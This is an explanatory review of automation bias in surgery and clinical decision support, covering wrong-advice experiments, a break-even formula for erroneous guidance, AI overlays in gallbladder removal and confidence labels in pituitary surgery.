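# Automation bias in surgery and clinical decision support: how surgeons and other clinicians respond when AI guidance is wrong

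## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's recommendation, or to assume that nothing is wrong because the system gave no alert, when other available evidence shows that the system is wrong. Psychologists first described it in pilots. It now concerns surgeons too, because software can add markings to the surgeon's screen during an operation.

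A surgeon shows automation bias if she follows a wrong suggestion because an automated system made it, even though she has the information and training to recognise the mistake. For example, during a gallbladder removal, a coloured line on the video monitor might mark a place to start cutting that is too close to the bile duct, which has to stay intact. The surgeon can see the tissue under the line and has the training to tell that a cut there would be a mistake, but she cuts there because of the line. Morais, Filicori and colleagues tested something similar with still images and mock suggestions. Their surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions, according to *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary in the surgical newsletter STITCHES.

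A commission error is doing something wrong because the system advised it, such as cutting along a line the software suggested in the wrong place. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, if the software colours dangerous areas red but leaves a duct uncoloured, the surgeon may assume that the area is safe because it isn't red.

An error counts as automation bias only if the advice caused it. Surgeons also cut in the wrong place when no software is in use, and if a surgeon would have chosen the same wrong line anyway, the mistake is an ordinary error even if a screen was showing that line.

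A surgeon who trusts a tool with a long record of being right, on a point the surgeon has no way to check, is not showing automation bias either. The decision is reasonable even if the tool fails and the outcome is bad. The definition depends on what evidence was available, and "available" is imprecise, because contrary evidence may take one glance to find or ten minutes of careful dissection.

Complacency is a separate problem, in which the user checks the system less. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 paper on machine learning in medicine, links it to systems that have generally been reliable and to users who are handling several tasks at the end of a shift. Reduced monitoring does no harm until the system errs, so a complacent surgeon may go years without a problem. A surgeon can also show automation bias without being complacent, by studying the tissue closely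 and then trusting the line the AI has drawn over their own judgment.

### From the cockpit to the clinic

In the 1990s Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots who flew with "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors. The researchers' explanation was that people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut).

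The pilots might have missed the same events without any automation. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, tested this possibility in *Automation*, a report for NASA. She had 80 students fly a simple computer simulation in which they steered, watched gauges and followed a map. Half of them had an automated aid that alerted them to events and showed them which button to press. Across 100 events, the aid failed to prompt the student six times and gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted another six times. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

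Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that came without a prompt, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, and nearly a quarter of them followed it every time. These errors do not seem to come from excessive faith in the aid, because students on average underestimated its accuracy. They put it at about 81%, when it was 94% for both prompts and instructions. Even with the new errors the aid caused, students gave more correct responses with it (88.67 out of 100) than without it (83.68).

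In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley broadened the field's vocabulary with the terms misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which includes both monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, commonly because of frequent false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a job without regard for what is left for the human to do.

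Telling people to trust automation less is not a general solution, because it can reduce misuse while increasing disuse. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, separated trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. A surgeon may trust a tool but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it because her hospital expects her to. The key measure is trust calibration, which is how closely a user's trust follows the system's actual reliability, case by case. Overtrust is more trust than the system's abilities justify, and distrust is less. A surgeon who trusts a 90% reliable tool at 90% on every image has the right average level of trust but doesn't know which tenth of the images to worry about.

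Medicine took up the idea through decision support, software that interprets tests or comments on orders. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients were treated unnecessarily with heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants. Surgery's professional bodies took up the idea later. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper from SAGES, an American society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, lists automation bias among the risks that come from the surgeon rather than from faulty code or data. It describes the danger as passive acceptance of an incorrect recommendation.

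### What a surgeon can check by looking

Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 surgeons for *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?* and found that 79.2% had never used AI during an operation, though 75.5% said they would be confident relying on a clinically validated tool. The surgeons rated five kinds of help from 1 to 5: recognition of anatomy (4.57), detection of structures at risk (4.45), an assistant that combines vision and language (3.94), guidance on decisions (3.51) and recognition of the current step of the operation (3.36). Broadly, they gave the highest ratings to the kinds of help whose output they could compare with what is in front of them.

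An overlay is colour, an outline or marks that software draws on the surgeon's view to show anatomy or a suggested place to cut. The surgeon can check an outline against an organ she can see, but she can't check a mark over a structure hidden by fat or scar, at least until she has dissected down to it. She can only partly check a suggested cutting zone, because she can see the tissue but has to judge whether it is safe to cut. BiotechHunter's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* contains the registration of a trial in live gallbladder surgery in which one model colours safe zones green and unsafe zones red, and another gives written feedback on three safety criteria.

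Surgical navigation tracks an instrument and shows its position on the patient's scan. The surgeon can check the display by touching a landmark she can see and comparing its position on the screen. She loses that check when the tip is behind bone or in a pool of blood, which is when navigation is most useful. In *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, Vaishya and Vaish (2026) contrast navigation, which can show a surgeon where an implant is, with an AI system, which may recommend where it should be. Examining the bone can confirm where the implant is but not whether the recommended position is right, because that depends on a plan.

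Clinicians can easily check an alert that appears, because it directs them to a particular line of the record, such as a drug allergy. When an alert fails to appear, they can catch the omission only by searching the whole record, which is the work alerts are meant to save.

Risk scores are even harder to check. If software puts a patient's risk of dying after heart surgery at 4.37%, a clinician can't confirm or refute that figure by examining the patient, or by seeing whether the patient survives. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, a 2026 review, adds that a probability with two decimal places can look more certain than the data behind it.

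Clinicians can check a language model's written advice by reading the chart and the guidelines. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* reports that surgeons who judged such advice on difficult heart operations tended to accept plausible but wrong reasoning too readily. It is reasonable to suspect that fluent prose misleads people more than a bare label would, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested this directly.

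### The wrong-advice experiment

It would be unethical to deliberately give a surgeon false guidance during a real operation, so most of the evidence comes from wrong-advice experiments. Researchers collect cases with known answers, attach advice to each, make some of the advice wrong, and record how clinicians respond.

A mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, has a typical design. Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the design strong but warns against applying its figures directly to practice, since no real product was involved. The frequency of errors also matters, because clinicians may grow suspicious if every third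 or fourth suggestion is wrong but may have stopped checking if only one in two hundred is.

The figure usually quoted from such experiments is the rate at which people accepted wrong advice. That rate means little without unaided accuracy, which is how often clinicians are right on the same cases without guidance. Suppose 60% of surgeons accept a misplaced cutting line. The line did no damage if 60% would have cut in the same place without it, but a great deal if only 5% would have.

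Unaided accuracy can be surprisingly low. In *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, a 2026 pilot study of an overlay for gallbladder surgery, trainees without the overlay scored only 64% and 62% on two tests of recognising the anatomy, although they were five or six years past their medical degrees and typically had experience of dozens of these operations. When unaided accuracy is this low, a good share of the mistakes people make under wrong advice would have happened anyway.

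One way to get the baseline is to include a control condition without the tool, which in Skitka's simulation meant a separate group of students. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* also included a control condition without decision support, so it could report that correct support cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. It could also separate the two kinds of error. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than in the control condition.

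The other way is to have each clinician judge every case twice, first alone and then with advice. Researchers can then count harmful switches, where a clinician changes a correct judgement to an incorrect one after seeing wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, once independently and once with AI support. The rate of harmful switches was 7%, although the experts' performance improved overall. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, recommends the same approach for clinical tools, with the first decision, the AI result and the final decision all recorded so that both corrections and harmful switches can be counted.

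Counting harmful switches, in which a clinician changes a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing AI advice, measures automation bias more directly than an acceptance rate does. But clinicians must first answer without the advice, and those who have committed to an answer may defend it. Surgeons also do not normally record where they would cut before the AI overlay appears. This two-step design may therefore understate how often clinicians follow wrong advice when they see it first.

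### When wrong advice outweighs right advice

If guidance helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong, how often can it be wrong before clinicians would do better without it? Let p0 be the probability that clinicians are right unaided, pc the probability that they are right with correct advice, and pw the probability that they are right with wrong advice. If a share w of the advice is wrong, their average accuracy is (1 − w) × pc + w × pw. Setting this equal to p0 and solving for w gives the break-even share:

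w = (pc − p0) / (pc − pw)

Guidance lowers average accuracy once the share of wrong advice exceeds a break-even point. In a hypothetical example, clinicians are right 75% of the time alone, 90% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice. The break-even share is (0.90 − 0.75) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.15 / 0.50, or 30%. A tool that is wrong 10% of the time would raise their accuracy from 75% to 85%, while one that is wrong 40% of the time would lower it to 70%.

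The break-even share depends on how accurate people are without the tool. For experts who are right 88% of the time alone, it drops to 4% if the other two numbers stay the same, because correct advice improves their accuracy only slightly and wrong advice reduces it by more than half. The same tool can therefore help trainees but make their teachers less accurate.

The formula assumes that p0 is the same whether the advice is right or wrong, and there is no reason to expect that. Systems tend to fail on harder cases. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* points out that a usually reliable system may make confident errors on cases unlike its training data. Wrong advice lowers clinicians' accuracy less than the average p0 implies if they also find these cases hard, and more if they find them easy.

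Skitka's simulation was of the second sort. Her figures imply that students without the aid were right on about 82% of the events where the aid worked properly and on nearly all of the 12 where it did not. Students with the aid were right on 94% and 47%, respectively. Comparing the two kinds of event separately puts the break-even share at about 20%, while the simple formula, using the students' overall unaided accuracy, gives 23%. The aid was wrong on only 12% of events, so students did better overall with it. The two estimates are close here, but they may not be in an operating room.

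The other limit is that accuracy counts all errors equally, although cutting a bile duct does far more harm than stopping to inspect a structure that turns out to be harmless. *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, a 2026 video study, makes the related point that a false alarm may not be a mistake in a real operation, where suspicion followed by a second look may be good practice. Weighting errors by harm can change the break-even share substantially. In the invented example, if each additional error under wrong advice does five times as much harm as each error that correct advice prevents, the break-even share falls from 30% to about 8%.

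## Surgeons shown wrong cutting suggestions in gallbladder surgery

Morais, Filicori and colleagues tested how surgeons respond to wrong cutting suggestions in gallbladder removal. The operation is routine, but a surgeon who misreads the anatomy can cut the main bile duct. Developers want to put AI markings on the screen to prevent that mistake, but a marking in the wrong place could cause it.

### The operation and the bile duct

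The gallbladder is a pouch under the liver that stores bile. A short tube called the cystic duct joins it to the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon cuts the cystic duct and the small artery beside it and leaves the common bile duct intact. Surgeons usually operate laparoscopically, working through small cuts while watching a camera picture on a monitor. In the robotic version, they control the instruments from a console. Fat hides the ducts at first, and scarring from inflammation can make them look much alike.

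An injury to the main duct can leave the patient with leaking bile, sepsis, a narrowed duct and repeated procedures to repair it. Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, put major injuries at about 0.15–0.36% of laparoscopic operations. Estimates that include milder injuries and bile leaks range from 0.4% to 1.5%. Surgeons in Japan did 118,825 of these operations in 2023, according to *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*. At the rates for major injury, roughly 180 to 430 of those patients would have been injured.

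Most bile duct injuries begin with a mistake of perception. Cosma and colleagues cite an analysis of 252 such injuries in which a visual illusion was the main cause in 97% of cases. Typically the surgeon mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct and keeps dissecting. Technical skill is not much help at that point, because the surgeon is working on the wrong duct.

The standard protection against cutting the wrong duct is a check called the critical view of safety. Before cutting the cystic duct or the cystic artery, the surgeon clears the fat and fibrous tissue from the triangle formed by the cystic duct, the duct that drains the liver, and the liver itself. The surgeon also frees the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, then confirms that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder.

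Severe inflammation can make the check unsafe or impossible to complete, and surgeons record it more often than they achieve it. Nijssen and colleagues, cited in the Japanese paper, compared operative notes with video and found that the notes recorded the critical view in 72% of cases, but the video showed it in only 35.2%. So if a misplaced line leads a surgeon to start dissecting in the wrong area, the check that should catch the mistake may be incomplete.

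Morais and colleagues used images from robotic operations, which may or may not carry a different risk of bile duct injury from laparoscopic ones. STITCHES's *Robotic cholecystectomy linked to fewer bile duct injuries in Texas data* (2026) reports 0.27 injuries per 1,000 robotic cases and 0.79 per 1,000 laparoscopic cases. Those figures are unadjusted and based on only 20 injuries among 32,740 inpatient cases. The difference may have arisen because surgeons chose the robot for easier patients.

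### Software that marks where to cut

GoNoGoNet is a computer-vision model that colours the live video of the operation, with green over areas it predicts are safe to dissect and red over areas it predicts are unsafe. Madani and colleagues trained it on "go" and "no-go" zones marked by surgeons, so its colours reproduce expert opinion about where to cut, and experts do not always agree. Gazete Oksijen's *Neşterin yanında algoritma* (2026), a Turkish version of a New York Times feature on the Canadian research, mentions a "yellow zone" that calls for human judgement and that the algorithms have not yet learned.

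The system in the Japanese paper, from Keio University in Tokyo, instead marks an "alert zone" that the Tokyo Guidelines, a widely used set of surgical recommendations, define by landmarks. Surgeons should stay above an imaginary line between those landmarks. This gives them something more definite to check, since a person who knows the landmarks can work out roughly where the line belongs. The system also marks the surface of the gallbladder, which surgeons should follow while separating the gallbladder from the liver.

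GoNoGoNet uses green to mark areas that are safe to dissect. The Keio system uses green for its alert zone, where surgeons should be careful, so a surgeon who moved between hospitals could misread an accurate overlay and dissect in the wrong place.

The Keio team measured accuracy by intersection over union, the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. A score of 1 means the outlines match exactly. For the alert zone, the average was 0.703 against markings by a surgeon who had helped develop the system and 0.706 against those of a surgeon who had not. If the two outlines are the same size, a score of 0.7 means about 82% of each lies inside the other. That is respectable for finding a region, but the outlines differ at the edge, which a surgeon needs to locate when deciding where to cut.

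The training images were also fairly easy for the software, because the team left out patients with moderate or severe inflammation and frames with blur, mist or water droplets. A system trained this way will probably do worst on the scarred gallbladders where surgeons most need help.

Some software checks the surgeon's work without marking a place to cut. DeepCVS, for example, gives written feedback on each of the three criteria for the critical view. Its mistakes could be more serious than a misplaced colour marking, because a false report that the view is complete would weaken the check that catches earlier errors. IHU Strasbourg's *Smart Intraoperative Reminder to Implement Safety Principles in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* registers a trial of a simpler tool, a reminder to verify the critical view before cutting the cystic duct. A reminder can't direct the surgeon to cut in the wrong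 place, but a surgeon who relies on it could skip the check when it fails to appear.

In October 2026, STITCHES summarized a study in which better prompts made a general-purpose AI's narration of gallbladder surgery sound more like a surgeon's but did not make its safety checks reliable.

### The Morais experiment

Morais and colleagues published their experiment in *Surgical Endoscopy* in November 2026. Nineteen surgeons looked at still frames from robotic gallbladder operations (20 in all) with overlays suggesting where to cut. The overlays were mock-ups, so the researchers could choose which suggestions were wrong. The surgeons accepted 43 of the 71 wrong suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones. Overall, they responded correctly to 65.4% of the suggestions, accepting correct ones or rejecting wrong ones.

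These figures are enough to reconstruct the rest. Let C be the number of correct suggestions. The surgeons made the right decision on 0.769 × C of those and on 28 of the 71 wrong ones, so:

(0.769 × C + 28) / (C + 71) = 0.654

Solving for C gives about 160 correct suggestions. If there were 160, the surgeons must have accepted 123 of them, and these counts reproduce the published percentages exactly.

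| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions | 123 | 37 | 160 |
| Wrong suggestions | 43 | 28 | 71 |
| All suggestions | 166 | 65 | 231 |

About 31% of the suggestions were therefore wrong. The total of 231 is puzzling, because 19 surgeons judging 20 frames each would give 380 answers. It is also not a multiple of 19, so the surgeons cannot all have contributed the same number. The experiment's two phases may account for some of the gap, but STITCHES does not explain what each phase measured.

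In the table, the surgeons' checking looks rather weak. Of all the suggestions, 31% were wrong, compared with 26% of those the surgeons accepted. A surgeon who accepted every suggestion would have been right 69% of the time, more often than the actual surgeons, who were right 65.4% of the time.

That comparison is a little unfair to the surgeons because it treats all errors as equally serious. By checking, they rejected 28 wrong suggestions but also 37 correct ones. The checking was worthwhile if catching a wrong suggestion matters at least 1.4 times as much as keeping a correct one, though they still missed three in five of the wrong suggestions.

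### Telling good suggestions from bad

The rate at which surgeons accept suggestions depends both on how well they can tell good suggestions from bad and on how willing they are to accept suggestions in general. Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates the two.

The theory assumes that each suggestion looks more or less right to the surgeon, who accepts it if it looks right enough. Correct suggestions look better on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. If H is the share of correct suggestions that surgeons accept and F is the share of wrong ones, then:

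d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The position is 0.74 for 76.9% and 0.27 for 60.6%, so d′ is about 0.47. A d′ of zero would mean that surgeons accepted good and bad suggestions at the same rate, and 0.47 is not far above that. Under the theory's usual assumptions, a surgeon with this sensitivity who saw one good and one bad suggestion side by side would pick the good one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

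The same two numbers also measure how willing the surgeons were to accept suggestions. The midpoint between 0.74 and 0.27 is about 0.50, so their threshold was shifted half a standard deviation towards acceptance. A more suspicious surgeon who was equally able to tell good suggestions from bad ones would reject more of both. Telling surgeons to be more sceptical could therefore move the threshold without improving d′.

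The value of 0.47 describes only this set of answers, not surgeons in general. If all 231 answers were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.1 to 0.8. But each surgeon gave several answers and the same frames came up repeatedly, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

Pooling surgeons' answers can also understate how well each one tells correct suggestions from wrong ones. For example, a trusting surgeon who accepts 98% of correct suggestions and 84% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1.0, and so does a wary surgeon who accepts 50% and 16%. Pooling their answers gives a d′ of about 0.64. If the 19 surgeons differed a lot in how trusting they were, the typical surgeon among them had a d′ above 0.47.

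### Whether the suggestions caused the errors

The published summary gives no figure for what the surgeons would have chosen unaided, so the 60.6% does not establish a rate of automation bias.

Without knowing how many of the same wrong lines surgeons would have accepted with no mention of AI, we can't tell how many of the 43 errors the AI label accounts for. If they would have judged 55% of those lines acceptable, the label accounts for only about four errors. If they would have accepted 15%, it accounts for about 32.

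Surgeons may instead have accepted wrong lines because the frames were hard to judge. Trainees in the Keio study often misjudged a cutting point without any overlay, even though they watched moving video of mostly uncomplicated operations. A still frame gives less information. In the operating room, a surgeon who doubts a line can move the camera, pull the tissue aside, or dissect a little in a safe place and look again, none of which is possible with a photograph. If the picture did not contain enough evidence to show that a line was wrong, accepting it was a mistake but not automation bias.

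Difficulty alone does not explain why these surgeons accepted most of both the good and the bad suggestions, since people who can't tell them apart could also reject most of both. The surgeons may have deferred to the overlay, or they may have had a generous idea of what counts as an acceptable place to cut. A study could help separate these explanations by showing different surgeons the same line and telling some that it came from an AI and others that a junior colleague drew it. It could also record each surgeon's own choice first and count harmful switches, as Aubreville did with pathologists.

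The kind of error also matters, because a line a few millimetres too low is harder to spot than one drawn across the common bile duct, and accepting the second is much more alarming. STITCHES does not describe how the researchers made their wrong suggestions, so the 43 acceptances could be mostly small errors or mostly serious ones. Its summary also does not break down the answers by surgeons' experience or confidence. Experience might well matter, since *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study lost less accuracy to wrong suggestions.

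It is hard to guess how the results would carry over to real operations. Surgeons have more evidence and a much stronger reason to be careful in real surgery than in a mock-up, but they also face bleeding, fatigue and other demands on their attention, and they have to keep judging the overlay while operating. Nearly a third of the suggestions were wrong, which may have made these surgeons warier than they would be of a system that seldom fails. There is also no sign that the mock system warned surgeons when a suggestion was doubtful, the way confidence labels do in pituitary surgery research.

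STITCHES concludes that human review "is not a reliable safety net" and that developers should test guidance tools for automation bias before clinical use. Both conclusions seem right whether surgeons let a wrong line through because the picture was ambiguous or because they trusted the machine, since the danger to the patient is the same. The cause does affect the remedy, because training surgeons to resist automation would do little for those who could not see the problem.

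### Trainees with a working overlay

The Keio pilot is the best counterpoint to the Morais result because it shows what an overlay can do when it works. Ten surgical trainees watched ten-second clips from ten operations, then answered a question about the final frame. Half the trainees had the overlay for the first five operations and half for the last five, so each operation was shown both with and without it.

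One set of questions was about whether the surgeon was about to make the first cut in a safe place. Trainees were right 58% of the time without the overlay and 90% with it. The other set was about the outline of the gallbladder's surface, and accuracy rose from 70% to 92% with the overlay. The paper's discussion gives different scores, 64% and 62% unaided (the figures mentioned earlier) and 90% and 88% aided, but the gain is large either way.

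With 50 answers in each condition, the increase from 58% to 90% is a rise from 29 correct answers to 45, which is a big improvement for a cheap intervention.

The guideline defines a safe starting point by its position relative to a line, and the overlay draws the boundary of the zone below that line, so a trainee could do well on the test by reading the answer off the screen. That might be fine in practice, since the tool is meant to show people where the line is, but a trainee who relies on the screen this way will also follow it when it is wrong. The Keio pilot included no deliberate errors, so it can't distinguish trainees who used the overlay to understand the anatomy from those who just followed the colours.

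Even so, the pilot puts a useful limit on how bad wrong overlays would have to be before trainees were better off without them. Take the worst case, in which trainees follow every wrong overlay and are right 0% of the time when it is wrong. Using the break-even formula with the 58% and 90% figures gives:

w = (0.90 − 0.58) / (0.90 − 0) = 0.36

On these assumptions, the overlay could be wrong in up to 36% of cases without lowering trainees' average accuracy, a larger share than in the Morais experiment. If an error the overlay causes is five times as harmful as one it prevents, the limit drops to about 10%. Both limits hold only if trainees working alone would do as well on the cases where the overlay fails as on other cases, which is doubtful, and if real operations resemble ten-second clips, which is even more doubtful.

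The two experiments do not contradict each other, because an overlay that is usually right could help trainees a good deal even if they never caught its mistakes.

### The Toronto trial

Researchers at University Health Network in Toronto are now testing AI guidance in live operations. Madani, who led the development of GoNoGoNet, is the principal investigator. The researchers plan to have ten surgeons or fellows (qualified surgeons in further training) do five gallbladder removals each, on 50 patients at two hospitals. According to a copy of the registration on the website Syfrah, they group the surgeons by characteristics such as experience and then randomize the surgeons rather than the patients, so each surgeon works either with AI or without it throughout.

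Surgeons in the AI group have both GoNoGoNet and DeepCVS on a monitor in the operating room. A research coordinator runs the software, and the surgeon can ask to switch between the two models or turn them off. Expert surgeons then review recordings of the operations without knowing which group each came from.

The main outcome is the proportion of operations in which the surgeon fully achieves the critical view of safety. According to the copy on MedPath, another trial registration site, the researchers will also measure how much of the dissection stayed above the "line of safety", survey the surgeons who used the AI, and check patients' charts for complications up to 30 days after surgery. The coordinator takes notes during each operation, including how often a senior surgeon steps in to mentor.

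None of these outcomes records what surgeons do when the AI is wrong. If a surgeon dissects below the line because GoNoGoNet has coloured that area green, the reviewers can mark the dissection as unsafe, but the planned measures don't link it to the overlay. They also don't show when a surgeon notices the same error, ignores the suggestion and dissects safely. The trial could find that AI improves average results and still miss a few errors that the AI caused.

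The trial is also too small to measure injuries. With 25 operations in each group and the usual rates of major injury, the expected number is less than 0.1 per group. To detect a fall in the injury rate from 0.3% to 0.15% by conventional statistical standards, a trial would need about 16,000 patients in each group, and more if it randomized by surgeon. Researchers therefore measure the critical view instead. Even on that measure, if the surgeons started from the 35.2% that Nijssen and colleagues found, the trial could reliably detect an increase only if the rate roughly doubled.

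The trial began in September 2025, and the researchers expected to finish patient follow-up by the end of July 2026. Clinical Trials Finder, a site that copies registry entries, still lists the trial as recruiting, and no results appear to be out yet. When Cosma and colleagues searched the literature in August 2026, they found 39 studies that directly developed or evaluated this kind of software. Six tested feasibility in live operations, and one followed a system after deployment. None showed fewer bile duct injuries or any other benefit to patients.

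The Toronto recordings could still show how surgeons respond to wrong guidance. Researchers could rerun GoNoGoNet on the videos, ask experts to mark when its colours were wrong, and look at where the surgeon cut next. The model would also make mistakes on videos from the control group, whose surgeons never saw its colours, so those videos would provide the comparison missing from the Morais figures.

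## Confidence labels and trust in pituitary surgery

Software usually draws equally crisp outlines whether or not it has found the right structure. A confidence label is a mark on the display that shows the system's estimate of how reliable its current output is, to warn surgeons when an outline is doubtful. Much of the experimental evidence on such labels in surgery comes from one group that builds software for operations on the pituitary gland, based at University College London (UCL) and the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery.

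### The operation through the nose

The pituitary is a small hormone gland under the brain, in a bony pocket called the sella. Its tumours can press on the optic nerves and damage vision. To remove one, the surgeon passes a thin camera and long instruments through the nose into an air space in the skull, where the wall of the sella shows as a bulge in the bone. The surgeon opens the bone there, then the membrane behind it, and takes out the tumour.

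The carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain, run on either side of the sella. A surgeon who opens the bone too far to one side can tear an artery, with devastating results. The sella is therefore the safe place to enter, and the surgeon needs to know where its edges are as well as its middle.

Surgeons find those edges mostly from the bumps that the arteries and nerves leave in the bone. The bumps vary between people, and large tumours or earlier operations can distort them. Surgical navigation helps, but it relies on a scan from before the operation and does not account for tissue that has moved since. A Doppler probe can detect blood flowing in an artery, though it means bringing in another instrument. Few surgeons get much practice, since most do only 10 to 20 of these operations a year, according to The Pituitary Foundation, a patient charity. *Critical views for safe surgical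 phase progression* (Zaletel, Khan and Wijekoon, 2026) sets out a consensus on what surgeons should see before moving from one phase to the next, much like the critical view of safety in gallbladder surgery.

### Scoring an outline

The UCL software analyses the video from the camera and draws an outline around the sella. To score an outline, the researchers compare it with one that experts have agreed on, using the Dice score:

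Dice = 2 × shared area / (area of first outline + area of second outline)

A Dice score of 1, or 100%, means the outlines match exactly, and 0 means they do not overlap. For example, if the true sella covers 100 small squares on the screen and a surgeon outlines 100 squares, 80 of them inside the sella, the Dice score is 2 × 80 / (100 + 100), or 80%.

Dice gives a higher score than intersection over union for the same overlap. The Keio team used intersection over union for its gallbladder overlay, which scored roughly 0.70, equivalent to a Dice score of about 0.82.

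The score treats every misplaced square alike, which is an important weakness here. In the example, the surgeon's other 20 squares might lie over a carotid artery, and following that outline could kill the patient. A more cautious surgeon who outlined only 67 squares, all inside the sella, would also score 80%, but the only harm would be an opening that is a bit small. Researchers therefore also count false positives (area marked as sella that is something else) and false negatives (sella left outside the outline).

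### Students, trainees and experts with the same outline

Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery*, tested the software on 24 people, six at each of four levels of experience. Each person outlined the sella on six still images. The software's outline then appeared over their own, and they could keep or change what they had drawn. The software did not yet show confidence labels.

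The average Dice score rose from 70.7% to 77.5%. The table shows the results by group, with errors as a percentage of the total area covered by either the participant's outline or the correct one.

| | Dice alone | Dice with AI | False positives, alone and with AI | False negatives, alone and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 66.2% | 78.9% | 22.4%, 17.6% | 28.2%, 17.3% |
| Junior trainees | 72.1% | 80.1% | 24.9%, 16.2% | 18.8%, 17.0% |
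| Intermediate trainees | 71.6% | 76.3% | 26.6%, 21.9% | 17.7%, 16.4% |
| Experts | 73.4% | 74.5% | 24.0%, 23.2% | 18.1%, 17.4% |
| Everyone | 70.7% | 77.5% | 24.6%, 19.8% | 20.7%, 17.0% |

False positives and false negatives both fell in every group. Overall, false positives fell slightly more, which is preferable because those are the errors that can lead a surgeon onto an artery. Students were the exception because their main error was leaving out too much of the sella, which the AI mostly corrected.

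Students scored higher than experts when both used the AI. The experts kept their own outline on 22 of 36 images. Khan and colleagues suggest that the experts were already so good that they had little to gain, or that they did not trust the software. The first explanation looks weak because the experts were barely ahead of the trainees without the AI, and two consultants who outlined the same images for the training data matched each other with a Dice score of 85.2%. The experts had room to improve, so keeping their own outlines looks more like disuse of a helpful tool. Another possible explanation is that they drew the edge of the sella by a slightly different rule from the one used for the reference outlines.

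Seeing the AI's outline also led some people to redraw decent outlines into worse ones. The published percentages imply that Dice scores fell on about 27 of the 144 images and rose on about 73. These numbers are approximate, because the paper counts only 76 changed outlines, which is hard to reconcile with 100 changed scores. A fall in Dice is not quite the same as a harmful switch, because the first outline was never simply right or wrong.

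No group took a second look without the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from looking twice. The researchers also picked clear frames, with little blood or blur, and planted no errors. They left the effect of a bad outline to a later experiment.

### The trust experiment

In June 2026 the group posted *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery*, an online experiment that randomized 70 clinicians with experience of these operations evenly to two versions of the display. The basic version outlined the sella on operative video. The enhanced version added confidence labels, and participants who saw it also received an explanation of the model and its previous publications. Sixty-four people finished, 31 with the basic display and 33 with the enhanced one.

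All participants marked the sella on six video clips, first alone and then with the option of using the AI. After each annotation, they rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7. Except for the last clip, the clips were ordered from the AI's best performance to its worst.

When the AI performed best, median trust was 5.00 in both groups. When it performed worst, median trust was 3.00 with the enhanced display and 3.67 with the basic one (p = 0.035). On the final clip, median trust was 3.67 with the enhanced display and 4.33 with the basic one (p = 0.019).

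The enhanced display made clinicians more suspicious of a bad outline without making them suspicious of a good one, which is roughly the pattern one would want from trust calibration. The effect is modest. Median trust fell by 1.33 points with the basic display and by 2.00 with the enhanced one, so about two-thirds of the fall occurred without labels. Clinicians who had just drawn their own outline could already see that the AI's was poor.

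Participants were more accurate with the AI than alone, but their average accuracy did not differ significantly between the two displays on either the AI's best clip or its worst. Senior clinicians had a higher median Dice score with the enhanced display when the AI was at its best (0.95 against 0.90), but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.066).

So a display can lower stated trust at the right moment without measurably improving average accuracy. A surgeon who sees an outline labelled as doubtful has reason not to rely on it, but she still has to locate the sella herself. At best, she uses her own judgement and is as accurate as she would have been unaided. If people with the basic display were already discounting the worst outlines, the labels could prevent few additional errors. Lower stated trust may also not reduce reliance, because someone can report a trust of 3 and still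 move her outline towards the one on the screen. And with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in accuracy.

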